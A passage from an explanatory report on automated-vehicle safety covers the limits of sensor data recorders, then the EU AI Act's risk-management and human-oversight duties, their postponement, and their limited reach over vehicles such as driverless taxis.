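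Storage limits how much sensor data a company can keep. If a car's sensors produce 50 megabytes a second, an hour of driving fills 180 gigabytes, but the last minute takes up only 3. The car can keep overwriting that minute and save it after a crash or hard braking. It would still not save the recording when it passed close to a pedestrian without detecting them. Saving some randomly chosen minutes as well would let a person look for such cases, but a 1 percent sample would miss 99 out of 100 of them on average, so random samples are better for finding frequent errors than rare ones.

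Recorders have been used in accident investigation longer than any other measure in this section. The NTSB could not have reconstructed the last seconds before the Tempe crash in such detail without the car's data. But a recorder does not prevent the first accident, and it leads to re-evaluation only if someone studies the data. The main objection is privacy, because the cameras also film passengers and passers-by.

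### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and to review and update it regularly. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and consider what it learns after the system goes on sale. Van Lier and colleagues explain that the provider must also judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. They note that the Act does not fully settle how to decide what is acceptable.

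Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

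These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in road-traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

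Even then, Articles 9 and 14 will not apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. The Act exempts products covered by certain sector laws, including those for cars, drones and marine equipment, from most of its requirements. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the sector laws. It must do the same for future rules on AI in airliners. Ships as a whole mainly follow international conventions and the law of the country where they are registered. A city's AI system for controlling traffic could therefore come under Article 14 in December 2027, but a driverless taxi in the same city would not.

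It makes sense to leave vehicles to specialised regulators because they know more about brakes and airworthiness than a general AI authority would. Schneider and colleagues point out that broad legal requirements can stay stable while technical standards change with the technology. But they find that current safety standards give too little guidance on highly automated systems, because most were written when systems were simpler and more self-contained. Until the sector rules are updated, the taxi company may have no specific duty to replace its map checks.

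Companies will have to pay for documentation, testing and trained overseers, and nobody can measure the benefits before the duties apply. The main objection to Article 14 is that a company could formally comply even if its overseer catches few errors. If the Commission adapts the article for driverless taxis, it will have to decide who the overseer is, how many cars she can supervise and how quickly she must be able to act. It could also require companies to test how many errors she catches under those conditions.
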